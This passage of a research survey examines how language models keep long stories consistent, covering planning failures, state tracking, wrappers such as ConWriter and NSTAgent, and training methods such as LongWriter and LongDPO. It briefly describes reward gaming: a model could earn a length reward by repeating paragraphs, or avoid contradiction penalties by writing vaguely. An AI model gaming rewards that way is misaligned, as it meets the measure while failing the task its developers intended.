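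The shortcut makes all the later tokens easy to predict, and the model gets little useful training on the first choice, the only one that requires looking ahead. When it has to write the path by itself, it picks a direction at random and follows it without error, even if it leads to the wrong end. A later paper, *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024), reports that two versions of GPT-2 and one model with a different architecture, Mamba, did no better than chance even with two paths.

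A mystery novel has a similar structure, since the clue in chapter 2 depends on the solution in chapter 20. A model that learns from finished novels can predict the solution from the clues without learning how to choose clues for a solution it hasn't written yet. This is a reason to expect trouble with long plots, apart from the shortage of long training examples.

Bachmann and Nagarajan conclude that no checking program could recover a plan the model never learned. A checker could still find the right path in a two-path graph by making the model try again. But if a story required 20 such choices and the checker could test only the finished result, random guessing would take about a million attempts on average.

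A model could avoid this problem by first working out the route backwards from F in its written reasoning. Each point on the path has only one predecessor, so the model would never have to guess. A novelist does much the same by deciding on the murderer before writing chapter 1. Bachmann and Nagarajan also had some success with training a model to predict several future tokens without seeing the correct ones in between, but *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task* notes that this didn't work consistently. The experiments show that next-token training *can* fail to teach a model to plan, but not how often this happens in a large model trained on many kinds of text and then with rewards.

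### Keeping track of changes

A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, passes each token through a fixed number of layers, or stages of calculation. The model therefore has the same number of stages to compute the next token whether the text so far describes three events or three thousand.

Suppose that a key is in box 1 of five boxes, and someone makes these swaps:

1. Swap the contents of boxes 1 and 4.
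2. Swap the contents of boxes 4 and 2.
3. Swap the contents of boxes 3 and 5.
4. Swap the contents of boxes 2 and 5.

The key moves to box 4, then to box 2, stays there during the third swap, and ends in box 5. If the same swaps happened in reverse order, it would end in box 4. To know what a swap does to the key, you have to know where the earlier swaps left it.

Adding a list of numbers is different because the order doesn't matter. In theory, a fixed number of layers can add up a list of any length. Sinha and colleagues contrast this with multiplying a chain of 2 × 2 matrices, where order matters. Computer scientists generally believe, but haven't proved, that no fixed number of layers can multiply chains of every length.

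Writing out its reasoning relaxes this limit for a model. If it writes "the key is now in box 4" after the first swap, that sentence becomes part of its context, and the next swap needs only one small update. Each token it writes requires another pass through all the layers, so the number of steps it can do in sequence grows with the length of its reasoning.

When Sinha and colleagues tested models on the matrix task, none could multiply even two matrices without written reasoning, and models did far better with it. Multiplying two small matrices takes only eight multiplications and four additions, which is well below the theoretical limit, so the limit can't explain this failure. It also can't explain why models without written reasoning failed to add more than six numbers.

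The running-sum task also shows that models have trouble keeping a total up to date while doing something else, even when each operation is easy for them. They were nearly perfect at looking up a number and at adding two numbers when they did each separately. When they were given the numbers and only had to keep a running total, their accuracy slowly declined, and it was considerably worse when they also had to look the numbers up.

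Newer models can do more without written reasoning, though how much more is uncertain. *Think Fast* (2026) estimates that GPT-5.5, without written reasoning, has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a person about 3 minutes. The plausible range is wide, from 0.8 to 62 minutes, partly because the model does very well on some tasks that take people a long time, such as reading and judging a long record of an agent's actions.

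The text of a story is only a partial record of what has changed. "Ben put the key in his coat" is easy to find later. But if Ben then lends the coat to Clara, and Clara leaves it on a train, the text may never state that the key is gone. A model that writes without reasoning first has to infer this from scattered sentences while writing the scene where someone tries to unlock the cellar door. Reasoning lets the model write down where the key is before it starts the scene, but a wrong note adds an error to the context that the model may build on.

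## What do wrappers do, and how much do they help?

A model that reasons before each scene can write down which character has a key, but nothing ensures that it does so or prevents a wrong note from spoiling the next scene. A wrapper gives this work to an outside program, which can store the note, supply it when a scene needs it, and reject a draft that conflicts with it.

### Planning before writing

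The oldest method is to have the model write an outline first. The program has the model write a premise, a cast and a list of chapters, then the chapters one at a time with the outline in the prompt. In a mystery, this settles who the murderer is before the model chooses a clue for chapter 2. Wan and Chen describe how two early systems, Re3 (2022) and DOC (2023), expand and revise the outline in several rounds. Both systems finalize it before any chapter is written.

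Such a plan can become outdated as soon as the model invents something. For example, the outline might have Ben meet Anna on the bridge in chapter 9, but the model ends chapter 3 with the bridge burning down. In chapter 9 it then has to contradict either the outline or its own earlier text.

DOME, the system in *Generating Long-form Story Using Dynamic Hierarchical Outlining with Memory-Enhancement* (2024), adjusts its detailed outline as it writes. It also stores facts from the text written so far as short statements, such as "Ben, owns, cellar key", and retrieves the relevant ones before writing the next part. On an automatic measure of conflicts, DOME scored 15.2% lower than Qwen1.5-72B-Chat writing unaided, and 27.3% lower than Re3. These figures imply that Re3's stories contained more conflicts than the unaided model's, so writing from an outline, as Re3 does, doesn't necessarily make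 a story more consistent.

SuperWriter (2025) adds a revision step in which the model evaluates and rewrites its own drafts. That may not help much if the model has nothing to check a draft against. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that self-correction doesn't reliably improve reasoning without some grounding outside the model.

SuperWriter and DOME did worse than GPT-5 alone on ConStory-Bench, but the underlying models differ. Measuring how much a wrapper contributes requires running the same model with and without it.

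### Checking each scene against a record

Suppose that a story record contains "the bridge burned on Monday", and the next scene takes place on Tuesday, when Ben has to get to the mill across the river. *ConWriter* describes a program of the same name that would handle the scene roughly like this:

1. The program looks up the entries that concern the scene, including those for Ben, the mill and the bridge.
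2. It lists what must be true beforehand (Ben is on the east bank), what must change (he reaches the mill), and what must not happen (anyone using the bridge).
3. The model drafts the scene and writes, "Ben hurried across the bridge and reached the mill by noon."
4. The program compares the draft with the lists and finds the clash.
5. The model rewrites only the faulty sentence: "Ben waded across at the ford and reached the mill by noon."
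6. The program checks the scene again. If it passes, the program adds it to the story and updates the record, so that Ben is now at the mill, in wet boots.

If several repairs fail, the program rejects the scene and leaves the record unchanged, so later scenes don't build on a mistake it has caught.

The method depends on the record being complete and on the checker interpreting the prose correctly. If the program didn't record Monday's fire, it has no basis for flagging the crossing on Tuesday. It might also miss the contradiction if the draft has Ben take "his usual way to the mill" without mentioning the bridge. A crossing isn't always an error, because the villagers may have laid planks over the gap on Monday night.

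*SCORE* (Yi, He and colleagues, 2025) applies a simpler version of this idea to important objects. The program records each object as active, lost or destroyed. If a lost or destroyed object reappears without explanation, the program flags an error and keeps the old status. The exception for explained reappearances matters because a character might find a lost ring, for example. The mathematical appendix doesn't allow for this, since it treats "lost" as permanent.

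Yi and colleagues tested SCORE on finished episodes, so their results show how well it helps a model judge a story rather than write one. Adding SCORE raised the consistency score from 86.8 to 88.7 for GPT-4o and from 78.2 to 82.6 for GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o's score for tracking objects rose from 0 to 96, but the zero is probably due to the set-up, because the unaided model received no object records or guidance about the story's details.

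### What ConWriter gains and costs

ConWriter checks scenes during writing, and its tests compare the same model with and without it. They use 20 requests from ConStory-Bench at each of three minimum lengths, with the benchmark's original judge, o4-mini. The table gives errors per 10,000 words, first without the wrapper and then with it.

| Model | At least 3,000 words | At least 6,000 words | At least 12,000 words |
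|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 0.17 → 0.04 | 0.41 → 0.07 | 0.33 → 0.16 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1.07 → 0.13 | 0.64 → 0.30 | 0.66 → 0.33 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0 → 0 | 0.25 → 0.05 | 0.08 → 0.03 |

Some of these reductions are based on very few errors. At 3,000 words, the averages for Qwen3.5-Plus work out to one detected error in 20 stories both with and without the wrapper. The rate fell by 79% only because the error with the wrapper was in a much longer story. For GPT-5.4-nano at 12,000 words, the 59% reduction is from two errors to one.

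The best evidence comes from DeepSeek-V4-Flash at 12,000 words, where errors fell from about 16 to about 8 in stories of similar length. Even this result may slightly overstate how much the wrapper helps, because ConWriter checks for the same broad kinds of error as the benchmark's judge.

Removing parts of the wrapper also made DeepSeek's 3,000-word stories worse. The error rate rose from 0.13 to 0.75 without the record of changing facts, to 0.68 without the structured checks, and to 0.55 without a monitor that directs extra checking to uncertain passages. The rate of 0.13 again comes from a single error, so the ranking of the three parts is not very informative. The monitor is similar to what Li and colleagues suggested, which was that high entropy could trigger a check. When a model's provider doesn't release token probabilities, ConWriter estimates uncertainty from word variety and punctuation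 instead.

The cost is considerable. On five requests to continue a story, ConWriter used this many tokens per story:

| Model | Without ConWriter | With ConWriter | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 375,833 | 1,158,532 | 3.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62,958 | 495,750 | 7.9 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 39,362 | 508,539 | 12.9 |

The "direct" stories in the cost test averaged 10 to 27 calls each, presumably because the models had to keep going until they reached the minimum length. The test therefore compares an elaborate wrapper with a very simple one, not with single-pass generation.

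A strong model may also respond badly to repeated correction. With GPT-5, ConWriter reduced the error rate at 3,000 words from 0.31 to 0.07, but longer runs didn't reliably finish. When the checker reported many problems, GPT-5 sometimes failed to fix them, or fixed them but missed the required length.

In the same tests, errors per word didn't always rise with length. Grok 4 Fast, writing directly, made 1.39 errors per 10,000 words in 3,000-word stories, 0.48 at 6,000 words and 0.41 at 12,000. Qwen3.5-Plus's rate went from 0.17 to 0.41, then to 0.33. With only 20 stories per length, a few errors can change the trend, and the judge may miss more errors in longer stories. Still, these results don't suggest that models contradict themselves more and more often per page as stories get longer, at least up to 12,000 words.

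### Four wrappers on the same models

Wan and Chen compared direct writing with four wrappers, using the same two models and stories of about 10,000 words. One wrapper was DOME. Another, StoryWriter, gives the model a plan of events and a compressed history. A third keeps a rolling summary that the model rewrites after every chapter.

The fourth, NSTAgent, is Wan and Chen's own. Before each chapter, the model receives the original request, a fixed outline and a record in three parts. The first part describes each character's current situation, including where they are, what they know and what they own. The second lists past events that aren't in the outline, and the third lists unresolved plot threads, such as a planted clue or an unanswered question. When Anna gives Ben the key, the model overwrites both their entries, so the record contains no outdated statement about the key. The model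 can also search earlier chapters and correct mistakes in them, which is impossible in single-pass generation.

| Method | DeepSeek-V4-Flash: errors per 10,000 words | GPT-5.6 Luna: errors per 10,000 words | DeepSeek: writing quality | Luna: writing quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 9.3 | 8.0 | 8.7 | 9.2 |
| DOME | 16.8 | 11.4 | 4.9 | 7.0 |
| StoryWriter | 11.8 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 8.4 |
| Rolling summary | 9.2 | 6.7 | 8.9 | 9.2 |
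| NSTAgent | 6.4 | 6.8 | 9.0 | 9.3 |

Wan and Chen's stricter judge counts every contradiction, so these rates aren't comparable with ConWriter's. In the table, NSTAgent reduced DeepSeek's errors by 31% and Luna's by 14%. A plain rolling summary did as well as NSTAgent for Luna.

In Wan and Chen's tests, DOME made both models worse. In ConWriter's, it raised Qwen3.5-Plus's error rate at 3,000 words from 0.17 to 0.85 but lowered DeepSeek's from 1.07 to 0.70. ConWriter favours the explanation that a loosely controlled plan or memory interferes with a model that can already keep track of the story. Another possible reason is that DOME gives the model an outline and some retrieved facts, whereas a model writing directly can read all its earlier prose. However, the two tests may not have used equivalent versions of DOME. Wan and Chen report thousands of memory calls per story, while ConWriter's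 cost figures show 16 to 32 calls in total.

The record should be most useful in stories much longer than those tested. Wan and Chen report that NSTAgent's error rate and writing quality didn't get noticeably worse between 10,000 and 100,000 words. At 100,000 words, the record still held only about a dozen characters and fewer than ten unkept promises.

### When the history no longer fits

A model that works as an agent for days, or that is writing the second volume of a novel, will eventually run out of context window. The most common solution is compaction, in which each new summary covers the previous summary and everything since.

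A summary can lose details each time it is rewritten. If a detail had a 95% chance of surviving each rewrite, it would have only a 29% chance of surviving the 24 rewrites needed for a 25-chapter novel. Wan and Chen note that summaries tend to drop details that seem minor but matter in a later chapter, and that exact facts can change from one version to the next without warning. Summaries can also lose the user's rules. If the user asked for no violence and the first ten chapters were peaceful, a plot summary might not mention violence at all. A simple precaution is to keep the user's request separate from the summary and send it in full each time, as NSTAgent does.

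An agent can also keep the full text in files. It writes its decisions and progress to a file, rereads that file after each compaction, and searches older material when it needs a detail. This preserves the exact wording, but the agent has to know what to look for. The vending-machine agents could also store notes, but they still lost track of their orders.

A more elaborate method lets the model examine its input by writing code. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a system in which a program stores the whole input as a variable in a Python session, so the input doesn't have to fit in the model's context window. At first, the model sees little more than the input's length and a short opening passage. If the input is a novel and the model needs to find out what has happened to the bridge, it could write a loop that splits the novel into chapters, asks another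 copy of the model about the bridge in each one, and collects the answers. The program runs the code and returns a short extract of the printed output, and the model writes more code until it has an answer.

Zhang and colleagues tested these methods with GPT-5, which had a context window of 272,000 tokens. The scores are out of 100. The file column shows results for OpenCode, a coding agent that had the input in a file.

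| Task | Input length in tokens | GPT-5 alone | Compaction | Input in a file | Recursive model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a body of code | 23,000–4.2 million | 24.0 | 58.0 | 64.0 | 62.0 |
| Questions that need several of 1,000 documents | 6–11 million | 0.0 | 70.5 | 94.0 | 91.3 |
| Classifying nearly every entry in a list and combining the results | 131,000 | 44.0 | 46.0 | 52.0 | 56.0 |
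| Finding pairs of entries that meet a condition | 32,000 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 4.8 | 58.0 |

In the first two tasks, GPT-5 alone did badly largely because the input often or always exceeded its context window. Compaction avoided this limit, but scored about 20 points lower on the document questions than the methods that kept the full text. Part of that gap may be because a much smaller model, GPT-5-nano, wrote the summaries. In the last two tasks, the input fit in the window, so compaction may never have run, and its scores there are little evidence of what summaries lose.

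Putting the input in a file did about as well as the recursive method on the first three tasks. The recursive method did much better only on the last, where the answer depends on almost every pair of entries. Part of its advantage there is that code can assemble a long answer from many small results, so the model doesn't have to write it out in full. On some tasks it cost more than GPT-5 alone, averaging $0.43 per question on the list task compared with $0.14.

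An independent test was less favourable. Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, ran the recursive method with DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2. Both models found a hidden fact in a long text every time on their own, but only 85% and 90% of the time with the wrapper. On shorter versions of the list task, the wrapper lowered Kimi K2's score from 86.6 to 60.0 and raised DeepSeek's from 0 to 42.1, though DeepSeek had scored zero because it wrote long explanations instead of answers in the required format. Each figure comes from one run of 20 questions, so the exact sizes of these changes are uncertain.

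The delays are harder to dismiss. DeepSeek took 3.6 seconds to answer an easy question directly, 89 seconds with the wrapper, and 345 seconds when the copies it called could call further copies. In one of these deeper runs, Wang asked for the "magic numbers" in the text. The model answered with 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126, the magic numbers of nuclear physics, which were unrelated to the text.

In Zhang and colleagues' test, GPT-5's score on the pairs task rose from 58.0 with one level of calls to 76.0 with three. With extra levels, Qwen3-Coder did better on the document questions but worse on the other three tasks. Zhang and colleagues attribute the declines to frequent syntax errors in its code, which carried over into the further calls. So the method seems to suit very long inputs and models that write reliable code, and to be a poor choice when the model can read the text directly.

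### A million steps without an error

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has practically no chance of completing a million steps without an error. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) completed a task of that length without an error by taking a vote among the model's answers at every step.

Meyerson and colleagues used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With $D$ disks, it takes at least $2^D - 1$ moves. In earlier tests, leading models usually succeeded with up to five or six disks (31 or 63 moves) and failed almost completely with more. Meyerson and colleagues used 20 disks, which require 1,048,575 moves.

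Their system, MAKER, makes every move a separate task. A call to the model includes the overall strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, but no other history. The model returns the next move and the resulting position. The program repeats the call until one answer has $k$ more votes than any other, then uses that answer to set up the next move. If each vote is right with probability $p$ and all the wrong votes agree with one another, which is the worst case, the chance of getting all $s$ steps right is

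$$P = \left(1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k\right)^{-s}$$

With per-step accuracy $p = 0.99$ and about a million steps, requiring a lead of three votes at each step gives a 34% chance of finishing without an error, and requiring a lead of four gives 99%. The lead needed grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer tasks need only a few more votes per step.

MAKER ran on GPT-4.1 mini, an inexpensive model without written-out reasoning, and required a lead of three votes. It made every move correctly, though one move took 18 rounds of voting. The program also discarded answers that were longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. These filters don't check whether a move is right, but around 10% of answers beyond about 700 tokens were wrong, compared with roughly one in a thousand shorter ones.

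The puzzle suits this method unusually well. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy, so the model didn't have to plan. The next move depends only on a short list of disk positions, whereas the next scene of a novel may depend on any earlier page. Each step also has a single right move, so the program can count identical votes. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary computer program could solve the puzzle. They chose it to test whether a model can carry out known instructions reliably.

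Voting on prose is harder, because two good versions of a paragraph will almost never match word for word. A program could instead take votes on narrower questions, such as whether Ben's route in the latest draft crosses the burned bridge. That would remove occasional slips, but not a misreading that most samples share. If the draft mentions only "his usual way to the mill" and most samples fail to connect it with the bridge, more votes make the wrong answer more likely to win.

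## Can training make one long output consistent?

A wrapper adds computation every time it runs. A developer could instead use it once to produce a set of long texts, then train a model to write such texts in a single pass. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *LongWriter* to address short outputs, a simpler problem than contradiction. In 2024, models that could read 100,000 tokens rarely wrote more than 2,000 words, even when the user asked for 10,000.

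### Why models stopped at 2,000 words

Bai and colleagues suspected that supervised fine-tuning limits output length, because hardly any of the examples developers use are longer than 2,000 words. They fine-tuned three copies of GLM-4-9B, a small open model, on a set of 180,000 examples, after removing those with answers longer than 500, 1,000 or 2,000 words. The longest outputs were about 600, 900 and 1,800 words, respectively. Pretraining had included much longer texts, so the fine-tuning examples were limiting the model's output length.

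To get longer examples, Bai and colleagues built a wrapper called AgentWrite. Asked for a 30,000-word history of the Roman Empire, AgentWrite first has a model outline the paragraphs and set a length for each, such as 700 words on the empire's origins. It then requests the paragraphs one at a time, supplying the outline and everything written so far. GPT-4o wrote up to about 20,000 words this way. When AgentWrite requested all the paragraphs at once, so that none could build on the others, coherence ratings fell by 6%.

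Bai and colleagues used GPT-4o with the AgentWrite wrapper to answer 6,000 requests. They removed leftover labels such as "paragraph 1" from the answers and mixed them with the ordinary examples. They then fine-tuned GLM-4-9B and Llama-3.1-8B on the mixture. The resulting LongWriter models could write 10,000 to 20,000 words in a single call without the wrapper. This is the third reading of "trained, without a wrapper", in which the wrapper is used only to make training data.

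### Longer, but more consistent?

Their test, LongBench-Write, has 120 requests and scores length and quality separately. If the user asks for $l$ words and the model writes $l'$, the length score is

$$S_l = \begin{cases} 100 \cdot \max\left(0,\; 1 - \dfrac{l'/l - 1}{3}\right) & \text{if } l' > l \\[2ex] 100 \cdot \max\left(0,\; 1 - \dfrac{l/l' - 1}{2}\right) & \text{if } l' \le l \end{cases}$$

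A text of 5,000 words scores 50 if the user asked for 10,000, and a text less than a third as long as requested scores 0. For quality, GPT-4o rates each text on relevance, accuracy, coherence, clarity, breadth and depth, and reading experience, and the score is the average. On the 27 requests for at least 4,000 words, the results were as follows:

| Model | Length score | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
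| GPT-4o | 5.6 | 85.3 |
| GPT-4o with AgentWrite | 86.8 | 87.5 |
| GLM-4-9B-chat with AgentWrite | 55.8 | 78.6 |
| GLM-4-9B fine-tuned without the long examples | 0 | 71.9 |
| LongWriter-9B | 80.3 | 77.3 |
| LongWriter-9B with preference training | 90.3 | 81.6 |

LongWriter-9B met the requested length better on its own than a model of the same size did inside the AgentWrite wrapper, with nearly the same quality. But its training examples came from a stronger model, so it learned from that model as well as from the wrapper.

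The results provide much less evidence about consistency. Coherence is only one of the six ratings, and the long examples improved quality mainly in breadth and depth. AgentWrite also keeps no record of facts and never checks a draft, so any contradiction GPT-4o wrote could end up in the training examples. Bai and colleagues suggest adding checks and revisions in future work.

LongWriter reports one other test of coherence. If a text is coherent, a model reading it should find the later parts easier to predict, because the earlier parts supply names, topics and events. Two models did predict the later parts of LongWriter's outputs better, which is evidence that the outputs weren't just unrelated passages. But repetition also makes text easier to predict, and a single contradiction, such as a change in a character's eye colour, would barely affect an average over thousands of tokens.

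Bai and colleagues also tried training on existing writing such as books and articles, which might provide better examples because people have usually edited it. They took texts of 2,000 to 32,000 words and had a model write a request to fit each one. The model trained on these pairs scored 0 for length when asked for the longest outputs, so long examples aren't enough by themselves. Bai and colleagues blame messy web text and requests unlike those of real users.

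### A memory used only in training

The preference training in the last row of the table uses a method called direct preference optimisation, or DPO. For each prompt $x$ it needs a preferred output $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, and it minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

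Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed copy of it from before training, $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how far the model may depart from the copy. Training raises the probability of the preferred output relative to the rejected one.

If the outputs are two 10,000-word stories, the model learns which one is better but not which sentence weakened the other. *LongDPO* (Ping, Zeng et al., 2025) therefore compares one passage at a time. The prompt $x$ becomes the request plus the story so far, and $y_w$ and $y_l$ are two possible next passages.

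They find such pairs with Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play board games. At each step the model writes four candidate passages of up to 2,048 tokens. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, rates them on seven principles, and the search favours passages with high ratings while giving some weight to those it has explored less. Before accepting a passage, the program compares it with facts stored from the passages already chosen.

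Suppose the memory contains "Ben has the cellar key", but in the highest-rated candidate Anna unlocks the cellar. If the larger model detects the conflict, the program moves on to the next candidate, and the best consistent passage becomes the preferred one. If that passage's average rating is 2.5 out of 5 or lower, the writing model revises it using the larger model's criticism. Once trained, the model is used without the search, the memory or the critic.

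The rejected passage is picked at random from the remaining candidates, so in this example Anna's impossible visit to the cellar would be the rejected passage only about one time in three. Otherwise, the model would learn something about good writing from the pair but nothing about who has the key.

Ping and colleagues started from two existing LongWriter models and collected pairs for 2,500 requests. For the Llama version, quality on requests for at least 4,000 words rose from 79.2 to 85.1, compared with 80.9 after ordinary DPO. Without the revisions, average quality over all lengths rose by about 1 point instead of 3, so the criticism probably caused much of the improvement.

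One LongGenbench prompt asked for a year's plan with a visit to the farmers' market in week 10 and every five weeks after that. The original model included the week 10 visit but missed week 15, while the LongDPO model continued to include the visits. Across the whole 16,000-token test, the Llama model fulfilled 18.5% of specific instructions after LongDPO training, up from 9.8%. Ordinary DPO reached 16.3%, so most of the gain didn't require LongDPO's passage-by-passage training.

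Three annotators judged the trained models' outputs more consistent than the original models' in 61.7% of cases and less consistent in 21.6%. This is fairly direct evidence that the whole procedure helped, although any two annotators agreed only about 60% of the time. The comparison doesn't show how much the memory contributed. Ping and colleagues tested the memory separately on a benchmark for checking claims against documents, where accuracy was 73.7% with the memory and 72.3% without it. That benchmark doesn't measure how often the model contradicts itself when writing.

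### Learning from rewards without example texts

Imitating a wrapper's output has a built-in limit, because the examples are only as good as the model that wrote them. Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *LongWriter-Zero*, used reinforcement learning instead, starting from the 32-billion-parameter base model Qwen2.5-32B. For each request the model writes a group of outputs of up to 14,000 tokens each. If output $i$ receives reward $r_i$, its advantage is

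$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

where $G$ is the size of the group. Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Wu and colleagues average the advantages from three rewards:

- The length reward is highest when the output falls within a suitable range, such as 2,700 to 3,300 words for a 3,000-word essay. Another model estimates the range for each request.
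- The writing reward comes from a model trained on pairs of texts that people had ranked. It covers fluency, coherence and helpfulness together.
- The format reward requires one block of reasoning followed by one answer, and penalises passages that repeat one another.

The repetition penalty is there because a model can otherwise earn the length reward by writing nearly the same paragraph again and again.

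Wu and colleagues say the method uses no annotated or synthetic data. That is true of the example texts in the reinforcement learning stage, but people labelled the data for the writing reward. Before that stage, the final model trained on 30 billion tokens, mostly from books, reports and papers, with about 1% from the reasoning of an earlier version of the model.

On Arena-Write, an automatic judge compares texts in pairs, and the wins are converted into a chess-style rating. The model trained by reinforcement learning without written reasoning scored 668. Adding reasoning before the answer raised the score to 1,221, and adding the extra pretraining as well raised it to 1,447. DeepSeek-R1 scored 1,343 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1,185. When the same base model was instead fine-tuned on ordinary conversations and LongWriter's 6,000 examples, it scored 964, and the extra pretraining added only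 7 points.

Reasoning had a large effect on LongWriter-Zero, but Bai and colleagues had found almost none with LongWriter. When they trained LongWriter to write an outline before the text, its length score rose by about 2 points and its quality score fell by half a point. The results may differ because LongWriter imitated GPT-4o's outlines, while LongWriter-Zero could learn which plans led to better-scoring texts. However, the two experiments also differ in many other ways, including model size.

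### Can a model contain its own wrapper?

In LongWriter-Zero, all the planning happens before the answer begins. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *IS-CoT*, argue that such a plan has less and less influence as the text grows, and they train a model to keep planning while it writes. (An earlier attempt at building planning into one call, *Integrating Planning into Single-Turn Long-Form Text Generation* (2024), derived its plans from existing documents.) Their model, IS-Writer-8B, produces one uninterrupted output in a fixed pattern:

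1. It outlines the whole text and gives each section a number of words.
2. It plans the next section in detail.
3. It writes the section.
4. It reflects on how long the text is so far and whether it makes sense, and changes the remaining plan if necessary.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the text is finished.

A wrapper produced the training examples for this too. Two large models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-235B, wrote in this pattern while an outside program monitored each reflection. If the text was still too short, the program inserted the marker that opens the next plan to make the model continue. About 5,000 examples remained after filtering, and Sun and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to reproduce them, including the plans and reflections.

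On LongBench-Write's requests for at least 4,000 words, with GPT-4o mini as the judge, they compared the finished model with Qwen3-8B and with two reduced versions:

| Version | Length score | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 62.4 | 69.7 |
| Trained without interleaved planning | 84.2 | 81.9 |
| Trained without reflection | 81.8 | 84.2 |
| IS-Writer-8B | 86.8 | 84.2 |

More than four fifths of the improvement remained without the interleaved planning. This fits LongWriter's finding that models mostly lacked long examples, and it weakens the claim that fading plans were the main problem. Reflection improved length but made no difference to quality on these requests, although it raised quality by about 2 points across all lengths. With only 27 long requests, differences of 2 or 3 points may be due to chance.

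IS-Writer-8B also outscored the two large models that had written its examples, with a combined score for length and quality of 85 on these requests, compared with their 71 and 72. But the large models had the outside program's help when they wrote the examples and not when they took the test. The result therefore shows that a small model can retain some of the benefit of a wrapper, but not that it writes better than the large models do with one.

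IS-Writer-8B does some of the wrapper's work internally. It plans what to write next, estimates its progress and restates the plan in the same context window. However, it can't reject a finished section. If Ben has just crossed the burned bridge, ConWriter can replace the sentence before adding the scene to the story. IS-Writer-8B can flag the mistake in its reflection, but the sentence is already part of the output, so it can only add an explanation later, perhaps that the villagers had laid planks over the gap. Its reflections also come from the same model that made the mistake, and nothing requires them to be accurate. Researchers could test whether the reflections work as checks by altering a fact in a finished section and counting how often the next reflection mentions the conflict.

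Gurung and Lapata (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, train only the planning and keep much of the wrapper. A program gives the model a sketch of a novel, a summary of the chapters so far, notes on the main characters, the previous chapter and a short synopsis of the next one. The model reasons and writes a detailed plan, and a frozen copy of the model then turns the plan into a chapter.

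The reward doesn't involve a judge. Gurung and Lapata used 30 published novels, so they could measure whether a plan made the author's real next chapter easier to predict. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a model, and it equals 20 if the model on average gives each token a probability of 1 in 20. For a real chapter $y$, story material $x$ and plan $a$, the improvement is

$$I = \left(1 - \frac{\text{PPL}(y \mid x, a)}{\text{PPL}(y \mid x)}\right) \times 100$$

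If the plan lowers perplexity from 20 to 19.6, the improvement is 2%, which earns the full reward of 1. An improvement below 0.05% earns nothing. Before training, plans from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model made the real chapters 0.06% harder to predict on average.

This reward can penalise a contradiction without detecting it. If Ben drowned in chapter 4 and the plan for chapter 5 sends him to the mill, the plan won't help predict the author's chapter 5, which describes his funeral. But the reward also penalises a consistent plan that takes the story in a different direction from the author's. Human readers preferred the chapters written from the trained model's plans on almost every criterion, especially in science fiction and fantasy. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) has since reused the task and the reward.

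### What the judges miss

Apart from Ping and colleagues' human comparison, the evidence so far consists mostly of general quality ratings, which are a poor substitute for counting contradictions. A fluent story with one contradiction can easily be rated higher than a dull but consistent one. Judges also have preferences unrelated to consistency. For example, Sun and colleagues attribute some of the competing methods' high quality scores to a bias towards shorter texts.

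Another weakness of LongWriter-Zero's scores is that Qwen2.5-72B, the judge on Arena-Write, is also the base model for its writing reward. A smaller Qwen2.5 model scores WritingBench, the other main test, where LongWriter-Zero averaged 8.69 to Qwen3-235B's 8.68. Training may therefore have taught LongWriter-Zero to write what Qwen2.5 models score highly. That can't fully explain its results, because GPT-4.1 also judged it better than six other models, and human annotators preferred it to the two they compared it with. Still, literature was its weakest area on WritingBench, and on ConStory-Bench it had more detected contradictions per word than Claude Sonnet 4.5.

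A fairer test would run a contradiction checker on the same model before and after training, using stories of similar length. Developers could also reward the model for having fewer contradictions, or add logical constraints to the training loss, but the model might then learn to write vaguely, because a story that never mentions eye colour can't get it wrong. Developers would have to reward specific detail too, and if the checker finds only about half of the planted errors, training would not discourage the kinds it misses.

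### Chaining short problems into long ones

In mathematics, a program can check the answer exactly, so a lost fact is much easier to penalise. Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *h1*, build long problems by joining school arithmetic problems so that each needs the answer to the one before. One of their examples has three parts:

1. Weng earns $12 an hour and babysits for 50 minutes. How much does she earn?
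2. Betty wants a wallet that costs ten times the first answer, in dollars. She has half the money, her parents give her $15, and her grandparents give her twice as much as her parents. How much more does she need?
3. James writes a letter to each of two friends twice a week, and the number of pages in each letter is the second answer. How many pages does he write in a year?

Weng earns $10, so the wallet costs $100. Betty has $50 and receives $45, so she needs $5 more. That 5 carries into the next calculation, where James writes 5 × 2 × 2 × 52 = 1,040 pages. If the model had written $11 for Weng, Betty would need $10 and James would write 2,080 pages. A reward for the final answer alone therefore depends on every intermediate step, so nobody has to label them.

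A model that almost never succeeds receives almost no reward to learn from. Before training, Qwen2.5-3B, the model in the main experiment, solved 35% of two-problem chains and 3.6% of five-problem chains. If each of eight attempts at a chain had those chances of success, at least one would succeed 97% of the time for two problems but only 25% of the time for five. When every attempt fails, all the rewards are equal, so the advantages are zero.

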